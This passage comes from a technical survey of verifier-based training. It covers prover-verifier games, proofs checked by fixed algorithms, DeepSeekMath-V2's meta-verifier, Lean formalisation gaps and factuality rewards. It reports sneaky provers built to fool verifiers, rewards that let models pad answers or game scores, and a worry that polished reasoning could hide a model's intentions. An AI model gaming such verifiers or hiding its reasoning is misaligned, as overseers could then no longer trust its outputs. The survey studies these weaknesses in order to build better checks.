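| Breaks the role's rule on the answer | −2 | −2 |
| Keeps the rule, v′ zero or less | −2 | −2 |
| Keeps the rule, v′ above zero | v′ if the solver is right, −v′ if it is wrong | v′ |

The faithful translator's rule is to keep the solver's answer, and the sneaky translator's is to give a wrong one.

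The minus sign is presumably meant to discourage persuasive arguments for the solver's mistakes, but it only partly works. With four samples per group, v′ cannot exceed about 1.7. When the solver is wrong, a very persuasive translation therefore loses at most 1.7, while an unpersuasive one loses 2. In that case, a translation only slightly more persuasive than average gets the highest reward.

Kim and Lee prove that, in an idealised version of the game where the verifier moves first, the equilibria are exactly the cases in which the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. The proof assumes that a perfect verifier is available, but such a verifier could judge every answer correctly without using the explanation, so any text ending in the solver's answer would satisfy the theorem. Kirchner and colleagues prove a similar theorem with the same gap.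 In practice, the pressure to write a readable explanation comes from the verifier's limited ability, which neither theorem models.

The experiment used Llama-2-7b for the solver and translators and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier, and tested them on 1,024 school maths problems.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
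| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy had to be nearly the same as the solver's. A translator that copied the solver's text word for word would have matched that accuracy exactly, so it matters more whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They report only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

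The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven, because the translator started from a complete solution, whereas the prover in the ordinary game had to write its proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the low accuracy. The gap of about 35 points is much larger than the 20 points they cite from the original experiment.

### Whether a translation can be faithful

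Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. This is much weaker than requiring the translation to reflect how the solver reached that answer. For example, one of Yu and colleagues' models got the area of a square region right by describing a triangle with the same area. A translator could replace this with a correct derivation for the square and earn the full reward. The reader would get a better proof but wouldn't learn that the solver had misunderstood the region.

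A translator could instead keep the solver's steps and only make them clearer. The reward doesn't encourage this, since it depends only on the answer and the verifier's score. A researcher could test for it by changing a step in the solver's text, leaving the answer alone, and seeing whether the translation changes too. Even a step-by-step translation would be faithful only to the solver's text, and not necessarily to the computation behind it.

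How much this matters depends on what the reader wants. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a person can check an argument's content without knowing how the model arrived at its claim. A new derivation is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the area is right, but someone monitoring the solver for bad reasoning would need the original text. For monitoring, a translator has an advantage over the ordinary game because it leaves the solver's own reasoning unchanged. Kirchner and colleagues worry that training this reasoning to look good could teach a model to hide its intentions.

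### Models that prove their answers to a fixed algorithm

A learned verifier may fail against a trick it has never seen. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, replace it with a fixed algorithm V, whose reliability a person can establish mathematically. Let F(x) be the right answer to x. V is sound with error s if, for every prover P, every input x and every wrong answer y ≠ F(x),

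Pr[V accepts y after interacting with P] ≤ s.

The prover may know V's code and have unlimited computing power. The trained model's own success rate, which Amit and colleagues call verifiability, is an average:

verifiability = Pr[V accepts the model's answer], over inputs drawn from a given distribution.

A model with verifiability β must be right on at least a share β − s of those inputs.

They tested this on the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The proof is a pair of whole numbers, called Bézout coefficients. For 30 and 21, the greatest common divisor is 3, and −2 and 3 are suitable coefficients because

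−2 · 30 + 3 · 21 = 3.

A verifier can check this equation and confirm that 3 divides both 30 and 21. Any other common divisor must divide the left-hand side, and therefore 3, so none is larger than 3. No coefficients can make a wrong answer pass, so the soundness error is zero.

Amit and colleagues trained a network with 6 to 7 million parameters on transcripts that each contained two numbers, their greatest common divisor and a valid proof. In a second version, they added intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, a standard way to find the coefficients. The model trained on these transcripts also writes the steps, but the verifier receives only the final pair of coefficients.

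| Training | Right answers | Right and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | No proofs |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Annotated transcripts | 98.6% | 96.7% |

Learning to write proofs lowered accuracy by only about one point. With plain transcripts, however, 38.5% of the answers were right but lacked a valid proof. The model trained with annotations also proved its answers for some pairs that needed more steps of Euclid's algorithm than the annotations showed, so it learned to do more than copy steps.

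These proofs are not faithful explanations either. The model writes the answer before the proof, so the proof cannot have produced it.

### What the guarantees cover

The 96.7% is an average over pairs like those in training and could be lower on other inputs. Soundness holds for every input, so a user can rely on any answer whose proof the verifier accepts, even if the model is unreliable in general. With the OpenAI verifier, a high score means only that similar solutions, including those from the sneaky provers trained so far, were usually right. A new kind of attack could still produce a wrong solution with a high score.

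The stronger guarantee applies only where a suitable proof system exists. In theory, such systems exist for many problems, including every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. But someone must define the right answer precisely and write the verifier, and finding the proofs may take an impractical amount of computing. A school maths problem in ordinary English has no such verifier until someone translates it into a formal statement.

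Amit and colleagues also proposed rewarding a model whenever V accepts its proof, and they describe reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as an implementation of this idea. But most such training compares the model's answer with an answer key that users do not have. The model may become more accurate, but users still cannot verify a particular answer.

Hammond and Adam-Day tried to get closer to worst-case guarantees with a verifier that learns. They let it question the prover over several messages, and proved that the equilibria match valid proof systems if the losses depend on the worst input instead of the average one. In their main experiment, GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether a program contained a subtle bug, with GPT-4o as the prover. Questioning the prover raised accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone and reduced the share of programs that the verifier judged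 wrongly in all ten attempts. But a change to the training procedure also greatly improved the verifier trained alone, so the baseline was probably weak. The training also did not use the paper's worst-case methods, so the theorem does not apply to the resulting models.

Zhang and colleagues extend the theory to human verifiers, who make mistakes even when they follow a sound procedure. These verifiers check a claim piece by piece, such as the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Suppose a faulty schedule breaks a tenth of its requirements, and an organiser checks 30 requirements at random. An organiser who never makes a mistake has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of missing every conflict. But an organiser who wrongly sees a conflict in one check out of a hundred would reject a perfect schedule about 26% of the time. More checks would catch more faulty schedules but also reject more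 good ones, so the right number depends on how reliably people can carry out each check. Zhang and colleagues' simulations used a language model in place of the person, so they don't measure that reliability.

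## Graded proofs: training and checking the verifier's own explanation

A proof written in ordinary mathematical English usually has no final answer to compare with a key. Every attempt to prove a statement ends with the same claim, so a verifier has to judge the reasoning that leads to it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do this, then used its scores to train a model to write proofs. The verifier also writes a critique to justify each score, and the critique can be wrong even when the score is right.

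### Training on expert scores

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or critical gap got 0. The verifier sees the problem and the proof, but no reference solution. It lists the faults it finds and gives a score s′. If the expert's score is s, the verifier's reward is

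R_format · R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

R_format is 1 if the response follows the required format and 0 otherwise.

The list of faults does not affect this reward. Suppose a proof fails because its induction step assumes the conclusion, and the expert gives it 0. A verifier that gives it 0 because of a division by zero that isn't in the proof still earns the full reward. This is another case of outcome-only reward, where the score is the claim and the critique is the explanation.

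*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such mismatches are, using 888 model-written proofs with detailed expert annotations. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% counting only rejections whose critique agreed with the expert's. So about a quarter of its correct rejections came with wrong or incomplete reasons. Across 11 models, the average drop was 12.3 percentage points.

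### Grading the critique

The remedy in DeepSeekMath-V2 is a second verifier, the meta-verifier, which grades the first one's critique. Mathematicians scored a set of critiques from 0 to 1, according to whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained the meta-verifier to predict these scores, then added its output to the first verifier's reward:

R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta

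The imaginary division by zero should now get an R_meta of 0, which wipes out the reward for the correct score.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier scored the proofs as accurately as before. The chess experiments also improved the explanations while leaving the claims about the same. But the meta-verifier graded these critiques, and the verifier had been trained with rewards for critiques that the meta-verifier rated highly. Some of the gain may therefore reflect what this meta-verifier happens to favor, and Shao and colleagues give no comparable figure from mathematicians.

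Kong and colleagues ran a more independent test. They trained one verifier on verdicts alone and another on how well its whole critique agreed with an expert's, then compared both models' verdicts with expert verdicts on 94 held-out proofs. The second verifier rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs and the first rejected 67.3%, while both accepted about the same share of valid ones. The difference is only a few proofs, but it suggests that rewarding the critique can improve the verdict too.

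### Rewarding the proof writer

The verifier's score serves as the reward for the proof writer. Shao and colleagues also wanted the writer to find its own mistakes, because it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults. They therefore had it write a proof Y followed by an assessment Z in the same format as the verifier's critiques. The reward is

R = R_format · (0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z)

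R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_meta(Z)

Here R_Y = s is the verifier's score for the proof, and s′ is the score the writer gives itself. If the format is right, the reward works out as follows:

| Verifier's score | Writer's own assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives 1, with sound reasons | 1.00 |
| 1 | Gives 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | Gives 0.5 and names the real gap | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Gives 1 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
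| 0 | Gives 0 and names the fatal error | 0.24 |
| 0 | Gives 0 but invents the error | 0 |
| 0 | Gives 1 | 0 |

The writer always gets a higher reward for admitting a fault than for hiding it, provided the verifier also detects the fault. If the writer detects a fault that the verifier will miss, admitting it can lower the reward from 1 to 0.76. The second term therefore trains the writer to predict the verifier's score, which is the same as training it to be honest only when the verifier is right.

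In each round of training, the proof writer starts from the weights of the newly trained verifier. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this order. In that study, small Qwen2.5 models were trained only to judge whether their own answers to maths problems were correct. They then solved problems about as well as models trained to answer them, and the 7-billion-parameter version used about a quarter as many tokens. However, the labels came from final answers, so the result may not carry over to proofs.

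### Competition results and later systems

In competition tests, DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote 64 proofs for each problem and 64 critiques of each proof. It then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks, or for at most 16 rounds. Mathematicians marked the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, both gold-medal results. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

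Because people did the final marking, these results are good evidence that the proofs were sound and did not merely score well with the verifier. They don't show how much the critique grading contributed, since Shao and colleagues did not test a version without it.

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra with largely the same reward, but set the weight on the writer's self-assessment to zero. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. A gold-medal score therefore doesn't require a reward for self-assessment, though this system had separate verifiers to check its proofs during the search. The training data for another version of the model still included 52,016 examples of critique grading.

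Kong and colleagues kept the critique reward but gave the meta-verifier an expert's analysis of the same proof to make its job easier. *QED* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for open problems, reports that a single verifier tends to miss critical errors when it has to check the problem statement, citations, logic and individual steps all at once.

### Image regions and rated answers

The same gap appears outside proofs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, trained verifiers to judge whether an image matches its prompt. They point out that a reward for the verdict alone leaves the critique unsupervised, and that a model can often guess a true-or-false verdict. They had the verifier draw a box around the faulty region, which a program compares with a reference box:

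IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

A box of the right size that is off by half its width scores 1/3. No second model has to read the critique.

Boxes and written explanations led to nearly equal accuracy, although the paper claims that boxes did better. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.671 with boxes and 0.670 with explanations, up from 0.654 before training. As in chess, the main advantage of rules over a judge model is practical, since training steps were about a fifth shorter with boxes. But a box shows only where a fault is. If the prompt asks for a red cup and the image shows a blue one, a verifier that mistakes the fault for a missing handle can still draw the right box.

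Zhang and colleagues also found that separate rewards for the verdict and the box worked slightly better than a joint one (0.680 against 0.671). With the joint reward, a box gets no reward unless the verdict is right, so a model with poor verdicts learns little about locating faults. The product R_score · R_meta in DeepSeekMath-V2 has a similar drawback. However, separate rewards don't require the verdict and the box to agree.

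In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), Garg, Tekin and colleagues trained a verifier that reads two answers to a question, explains its judgment and rates each answer from 0 to 10. A rating v becomes a probability p, and each answer contributes to the reward:

p = 0.1 + 0.08 · v

reward = log p if the answer is right, log(1 − p) if it is wrong

A rating of 10 earns −0.11 for a right answer and −2.30 for a wrong one, so overconfidence sharply lowers the reward. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the best rating is 7.5. The reward makes the ratings more informative but does not depend on the explanation. Garg and colleagues also removed proof questions from the training data because automatic checks on them were unreliable.

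They tested whether the explanations were useful by showing them to a model that then wrote a final answer. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a 30-question maths competition, rose from 0.65 to 0.71, a gain of about two questions. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by only 0.01. The explanations also reveal which answer the verifier prefers, so the reasons they give may have contributed little even to the larger gain.

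### The regress of verifiers

The meta-verifier, which grades the verifier's critique, can invent faults just as the verifier can. This is because it lists the critique's faults before giving a score, but its reward depends only on the format and the score. Catching the invented faults would take a third verifier, which would need a fourth to check it.

Shao and colleagues reply that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, which is often true. Suppose a proof relies on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. Finding the mistake may take a while, but once a critic points to n = 40, anyone with a calculator can confirm that the result is 1,681 = 41 · 41. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires every critique to include a witness, such as a counterexample or a failing test, that a limited verifier can check. The regress stops if a fixed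 rule can check the witness.

The measurements are less conclusive. When Kong and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as an ordinary verifier, it rejected only 32.0% of invalid proofs for the right reasons. As a meta-verifier, the same model agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time, but it was given an expert's analysis, so it mostly had to compare two texts. The meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 works without an expert's analysis, and Shao and colleagues give no figures for how much easier its task is than ordinary verification.

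The argument also covers only faults that a critique reports. If the verifier reports none, the meta-verifier has no particular line to check. To confirm that the proof is sound, it would have to search the whole proof for faults, which is the verifier's original task.

For missed faults, Shao and colleagues rely on repeated sampling, which they also use to label new proofs automatically:

1. The verifier writes many independent critiques of a proof.
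2. The meta-verifier assesses each critique that reports a fault several times, and a majority vote decides whether the critique is valid.
3. If enough valid critiques agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no critique reports a valid fault, the proof gets 1. Otherwise they discard the proof or send it to an expert.

This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgments but don't give the rate of agreement.

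Critiques from one model are not independent. If each had an independent 10% chance of catching a flaw, 64 critiques would all miss it only about 0.1% of the time, but no number of critiques will catch a flaw that the model never recognises. For example, Moshkov and colleagues found a proof that relied on an invalid symmetry argument and reached a conclusion refuted by a counterexample. Three versions of Nemotron gave it full marks in all 24 judgments.

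Using models from other developers did not fully solve this. At the IMO, the official graders gave the system's solutions to two problems one point each out of seven. The system's verifiers overrated both solutions, as did a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

Stricter voting catches many errors but has a drawback. Moshkov and colleagues compared several voting rules on 300 difficult proofs, treating the jury's scores as correct.

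| Verifiers | Votes needed | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Two specially trained versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| Two specially trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |

The first rule is the best as measured by J = 1 − α − β, at 0.46, and the last is the worst, at 0.18. Moshkov and colleagues still chose the last because a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong proof, while a false rejection only delays it. That choice would be harder to defend for training labels, because rejecting four in five good proofs would teach the writer to avoid sound arguments.

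### What a formal proof check leaves open

A formal proof checker such as Lean avoids the regress because it tests every step by fixed rules, so no one has to trust a written critique. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a figure that shows why this is useful. In a Google DeepMind project on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, only 6.5% of the 200 candidate solutions graded were "meaningfully correct". *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, accepts only proofs that Lean has checked. However, Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement.

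*Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) started from a prose proof drafted by ChatGPT and used Aristotle, an automated prover, to produce formal proofs of its results. The authors noticed a gap in ChatGPT's draft only after Aristotle had finished. The argument needed a function that never gives two inputs the same output, but the function ChatGPT had defined sometimes did.

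The authors had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary language to discover that Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked. The final paper uses Aristotle's version. Because the formal proof was correct even though the written proof was not, training would have reinforced the faulty argument if a developer had used Lean's result as a reward for the draft.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, make a similar complaint about OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up. They argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem, but it doesn't show that the written argument works.

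The formal statement may also differ from the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such checks, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. People would notice this error because nobody could prove the statement. An error that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean would then accept a proof of the wrong statement.

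Such errors seem to be common in automatic translation. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) reports an informal test on 823 textbook problems in which Aristotle produced accepted proofs for 97.6%, but only 67.3% of the formal statements had the right meaning. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) traces mismatches to three sources: a faulty translation, missing detail in the original, and an original that did not say what its author meant. In the third case, even a perfect translation would state the wrong problem.

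Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This is usually less work than checking a proof, but it can still be a lot. In a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, according to the Xena blog, the essential definitions alone take up around 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that the statement was right was that the system had proved it.

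## Factual claims in long answers: extraction, evidence and stated confidence

A biography or a history answer is ordinary prose with dozens of claims in it, unlike a chess explanation, which can follow a fixed schema, or a proof, which can be checked in Lean. To train a model on such answers, a developer has to find the claims and then look for evidence on each one. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report that training this way makes answers considerably more accurate, but an independent attempt to reproduce five such methods found much smaller gains, and often none.

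### From prose to a score

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, described a pipeline that many later studies use:

1. A language model reads the answer sentence by sentence, with some surrounding text so that it can replace pronouns with names, and lists the verifiable claims.
2. It skips advice, opinions, fiction and anything else that evidence cannot settle.
3. A program searches Google for each claim and collects up to ten results.
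4. A language model judges whether the results support the claim.
5. A formula turns the verdicts into a score.

A verifiable claim describes "a single event or state with all necessary modifiers", such as the time and place. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is therefore one claim, and the evidence must support every part of it. Earlier tools split text into the smallest possible statements, including ones like "3.2 is a number", which a model in training would easily get credit for.

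Claims usually fail a check because the search found too little evidence to settle them. When people checked 320 claims against search results, they judged 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and the rest inconclusive. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a true but obscure claim can lower the score.

False rejections were also the more common error in a later audit. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, had two people label 300 claims. On the claims where the two agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. One likely cause is that verifiers rely heavily on matching words. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, describe a specialised verifier that rejected "Water boils at 100C" because the document gave the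 temperature as 212F. They found that the usual benchmarks for such verifiers mostly require finding a matching passage, and seldom require calculation or combining several facts.

### The incentive to say less

The simplest score is precision, the fraction of an answer's claims that are supported. An answer with 8 of 10 claims supported scores 0.8, while one with 2 of 2 supported scores 1.0, although it contains only a quarter as many supported claims. Adding a claim raises expected precision only if that claim is more likely to be supported than the average claim already in the answer. A model that is 99% sure of one fact and 90% sure of nine others therefore maximizes its expected precision by stating only the first.

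VeriScore's own formula counters this with a recall term, min(S/K, 1), where K is the number of supported claims expected in a full answer. The formula combines precision and recall into an F1 score, which simplifies to 2S/(T + K) when S is at most K. The table compares four possible scores, with K set to 10.

| Score | 8 of 10 supported | 2 of 2 supported | Another claim pays if its chance of support exceeds |
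|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, S/T | 0.80 | 1.00 | The current score |
| Smoothed precision, S/(T + 1) | 0.73 | 0.67 | The current score |
| F1 with K = 10 | 0.80 | 0.33 | Half the current score |
| All or nothing | 0 | 1 | 100%, so it never pays |

F1 looks like the best measure here, but the choice of K is somewhat arbitrary. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in answers from all the models they tested. Amatya and colleagues found that changing this pool of models could shift the F1 of identical answers by more than 0.1. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead extracts a list of relevant facts from retrieved documents and measures how many of them the answer covers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each training question, and adds a reward for general quality and a penalty for length. Such lists measure completeness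 more directly, but someone has to build one for every question.

### Rewarding detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with the reward

R = S/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · B

The second term rewards detail. The third term is meant to keep answers relevant, with B equal to 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's and 0 otherwise. A badly formatted response gets −1. Running the searches and checks in parallel cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds, which made it practical to score answers during reinforcement learning.

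The results are averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer better than the original model's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the most precise samples | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Then precision reward only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Then precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
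| Then precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Then all three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| Then all three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

In the fine-tuning stage, choosing the most precise of ten samples taught the model to say less, as expected. Reinforcement learning for precision alone taught it to say more. A better explanation than smoothing is that any claim safer than the current average raises precision, so a model can also improve its score by adding safe generalities. One early model, asked who Leon Wildes was, replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Smoothing can't explain much of the effect, because adding 1 to the denominator hardly matters when an answer has 40 claims.

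The relevance term largely fixed the padding but lowered precision by 1.6 points. The detail term made the padding worse, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues left it out of their main model. But a learned judge scores relevance, and no people rated the answers.

### All-or-nothing verdicts

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) dropped partial credit. Their verifier checks the whole answer against retrieved documents and scores it 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. Skipping claim extraction made the method two to four times faster than one based on VeriScore. Padding an answer with true statements does not raise its score, because they cannot make up for a false one.

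In principle, requiring every claim to pass strengthens the incentive to say less. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with twenty claims passes only 36% of the time, while "I don't know" always passes. A second term in the training objective, the KL penalty, keeps the answers informative. It grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened this penalty in one experiment, the model got its reward by giving very short, uninformative answers.

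With a suitable penalty, the share of unsupported claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly removed errors. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined to answer 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The loss of correct answers was modest, less than 15% in relative terms.

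Training on VeriScore instead reduced unsupported claims almost as much, to 40.6%, but lowered the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2. With the all-or-nothing reward, the AlpacaEval score was 53.9. This comparison is a little unfair, because the VeriScore reward apparently had no relevance term, and answers in the earlier Meta experiments got worse without one.

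The verifier also checks only for contradictions, so a false claim passes if no retrieved document mentions the subject. In Song and colleagues' sample, inconclusive claims outnumbered contradicted ones by 15 to 1. Reassuringly, the final evaluation still showed an improvement even though it required positive support for each claim.

### Whether the gains hold up

Two later studies make these results seem less certain. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained several models with both rewards and measured their VeriScore F1 on five question sets.

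| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Both rewards helped Llama but barely helped the smaller Qwen models. Differences in training are the more likely reason for the conflict with the earlier Qwen3-8B result, and they suggest that the method is sensitive to its settings. The different measure does not explain the conflict. By the formula 2S/(T + K), removing half the claims without losing correct ones should raise F1 substantially, yet the F1 for biographies rose only from 39.9 to 40.1 with the all-or-nothing reward.

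Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five factuality methods, including Meta's, and also used all five to train the same Llama model. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results. On the common tests, the only significant gains were a rise of 0.017 in one F1 score for the Meta method and a gain that was an artefact of very short answers. The artefact illustrates the incentive to say less. One method's biographies averaged 0.6 claims and had the highest precision, 0.374, compared with 0.351 for the untrained model, which averaged 27.6 claims.

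This is weaker evidence against the Meta method than it may seem, because the reproduction used only a tenth as much training as the published version and updated only a small set of added weights. Amatya and colleagues also criticize the method for rewarding filler, meaning true claims that do not address the question. Its reward does rise with filler. But 36% of its biographies contained filler, which is at the bottom of the range of 36% to about 46% for methods that gave long answers, so the reward may not have caused it.

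Their findings about measurement are harder to dismiss. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general questions. Checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods. Two runs of the claim extractor produced identical lists for fewer than half of the answers. A gain of a few points on one pipeline is therefore weak evidence that the answers have become more truthful.

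### Probes as cheap fact checkers

Searching the web for every claim is also expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of this work with probes on the hidden states of Gemma-3-12B. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, first labelled a set of claims and corrections, and the researchers trained the probes to predict its labels. The system has four stages:

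1. A probe finds the words that make a factual claim.
2. A second probe estimates the probability that the claim is false.
3. If the probability is high, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes a suitable reply.
4. A third probe grades retractions, and a fourth grades corrections.

The reward for reinforcement learning is the grade multiplied by the original model's ratings of whether the reply is readable and on topic. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini throughout.

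The full system reduced false claims by 58%, but training the model accounts for only part of this. About 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, 13 from repairing individual claims, and 35 from placing the repairs inside the answer, where they influenced the text that followed. According to *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary, the untrained model achieved 24.9 points of this last effect with the same probes. The 58% also depends on sampling 32 possible repairs for each doubtful claim and keeping the best.

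The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 versus 63.6). This makes sense because the reward depends on how well the model repairs a doubtful claim, not on the precision of the whole answer, so leaving out claims does not increase the reward. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the researchers had to steer the model towards a mix of 60% corrections and 40% retractions. The probes caught 56% of the false claims, and the model mishandled 42% of those. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so the system may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes, although Prasad and colleagues also checked samples by hand.

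The work is useful evidence on whether a developer can train on a probe without making it unreliable. The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text, so the model being trained can raise its score only by changing what it writes. Ananthula and Kumarappan's consistency heads, by contrast, changed the hidden states they read.

After training, the reward probes worked about as well on the new model's hidden states as on the original's. Goodfire takes this as a sign that changing behaviour was easier for the model than changing its internal representations. But a frozen probe is still a learned verifier, and a model could find wording that the probe scores too highly. Training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more optimisation might change the result. A probe on Gemma's hidden states probably also misses falsehoods that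 Gemma represents no differently from truths.

### Explaining a fact-check verdict

Fact checkers can also explain their verdicts, and Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do so. It reads a document and a claim, writes an explanation, and then decides whether the document supports the claim. Unlike the consistency loss in the FEVER experiment, the reinforcement stage of FaithLens scores the written explanation as well as the verdict:

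R = R_pred + R_exp + R_format

Each term is 0 or 1:

- R_pred is 1 if the model's verdict matches the correct label.
- R_exp is 1 if a novice model, an untuned Llama-3.1-8B, gives the correct label after reading the document, the claim and the explanation.
- R_format is 1 if the response has the required tags.

The terms have equal weight, so a helpful explanation can make up for a wrong verdict, as with Yu and colleagues' sufficiency reward. To test what R_exp adds, Si and colleagues scored the verdicts by average F1 over 12 datasets and had GPT-4.1 rate the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness.

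| Training | Verdict F1 | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without R_exp | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with R_exp | 86.4 | 90.4 |

As in chess, rewarding the explanation improved it considerably but hardly changed the claims. Human evaluators compared FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's on 120 samples. They preferred FaithLens's more often for informativeness (47% to 12%) and helpfulness (43% to 13%), but GPT-4o's more often for readability (23% to 15%). This comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanation reward, R_exp. The only evidence for that effect is GPT-4.1's ratings.

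R_exp can also reward an explanation that contains no reasons. If the explanation is only "The document does not support this claim", a novice that follows it will give the right label. Yu and colleagues' sufficiency test deletes the answer from the explanation before the reader sees it, but R_exp as defined has no such step. The novice can also be right without help, since there are only two possible labels. If the novice gives the right label regardless of the explanation, R_exp does not separate good explanations from bad ones.

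### Training a stated confidence

A model need not leave out a doubtful claim if it can say how doubtful the claim is. Suppose that it states a confidence s between 0 and 1, and the verdict v is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared-error score, also called the Brier score, is the penalty (s − v)². If the claim has probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = p(1 − p) + (s − p)²

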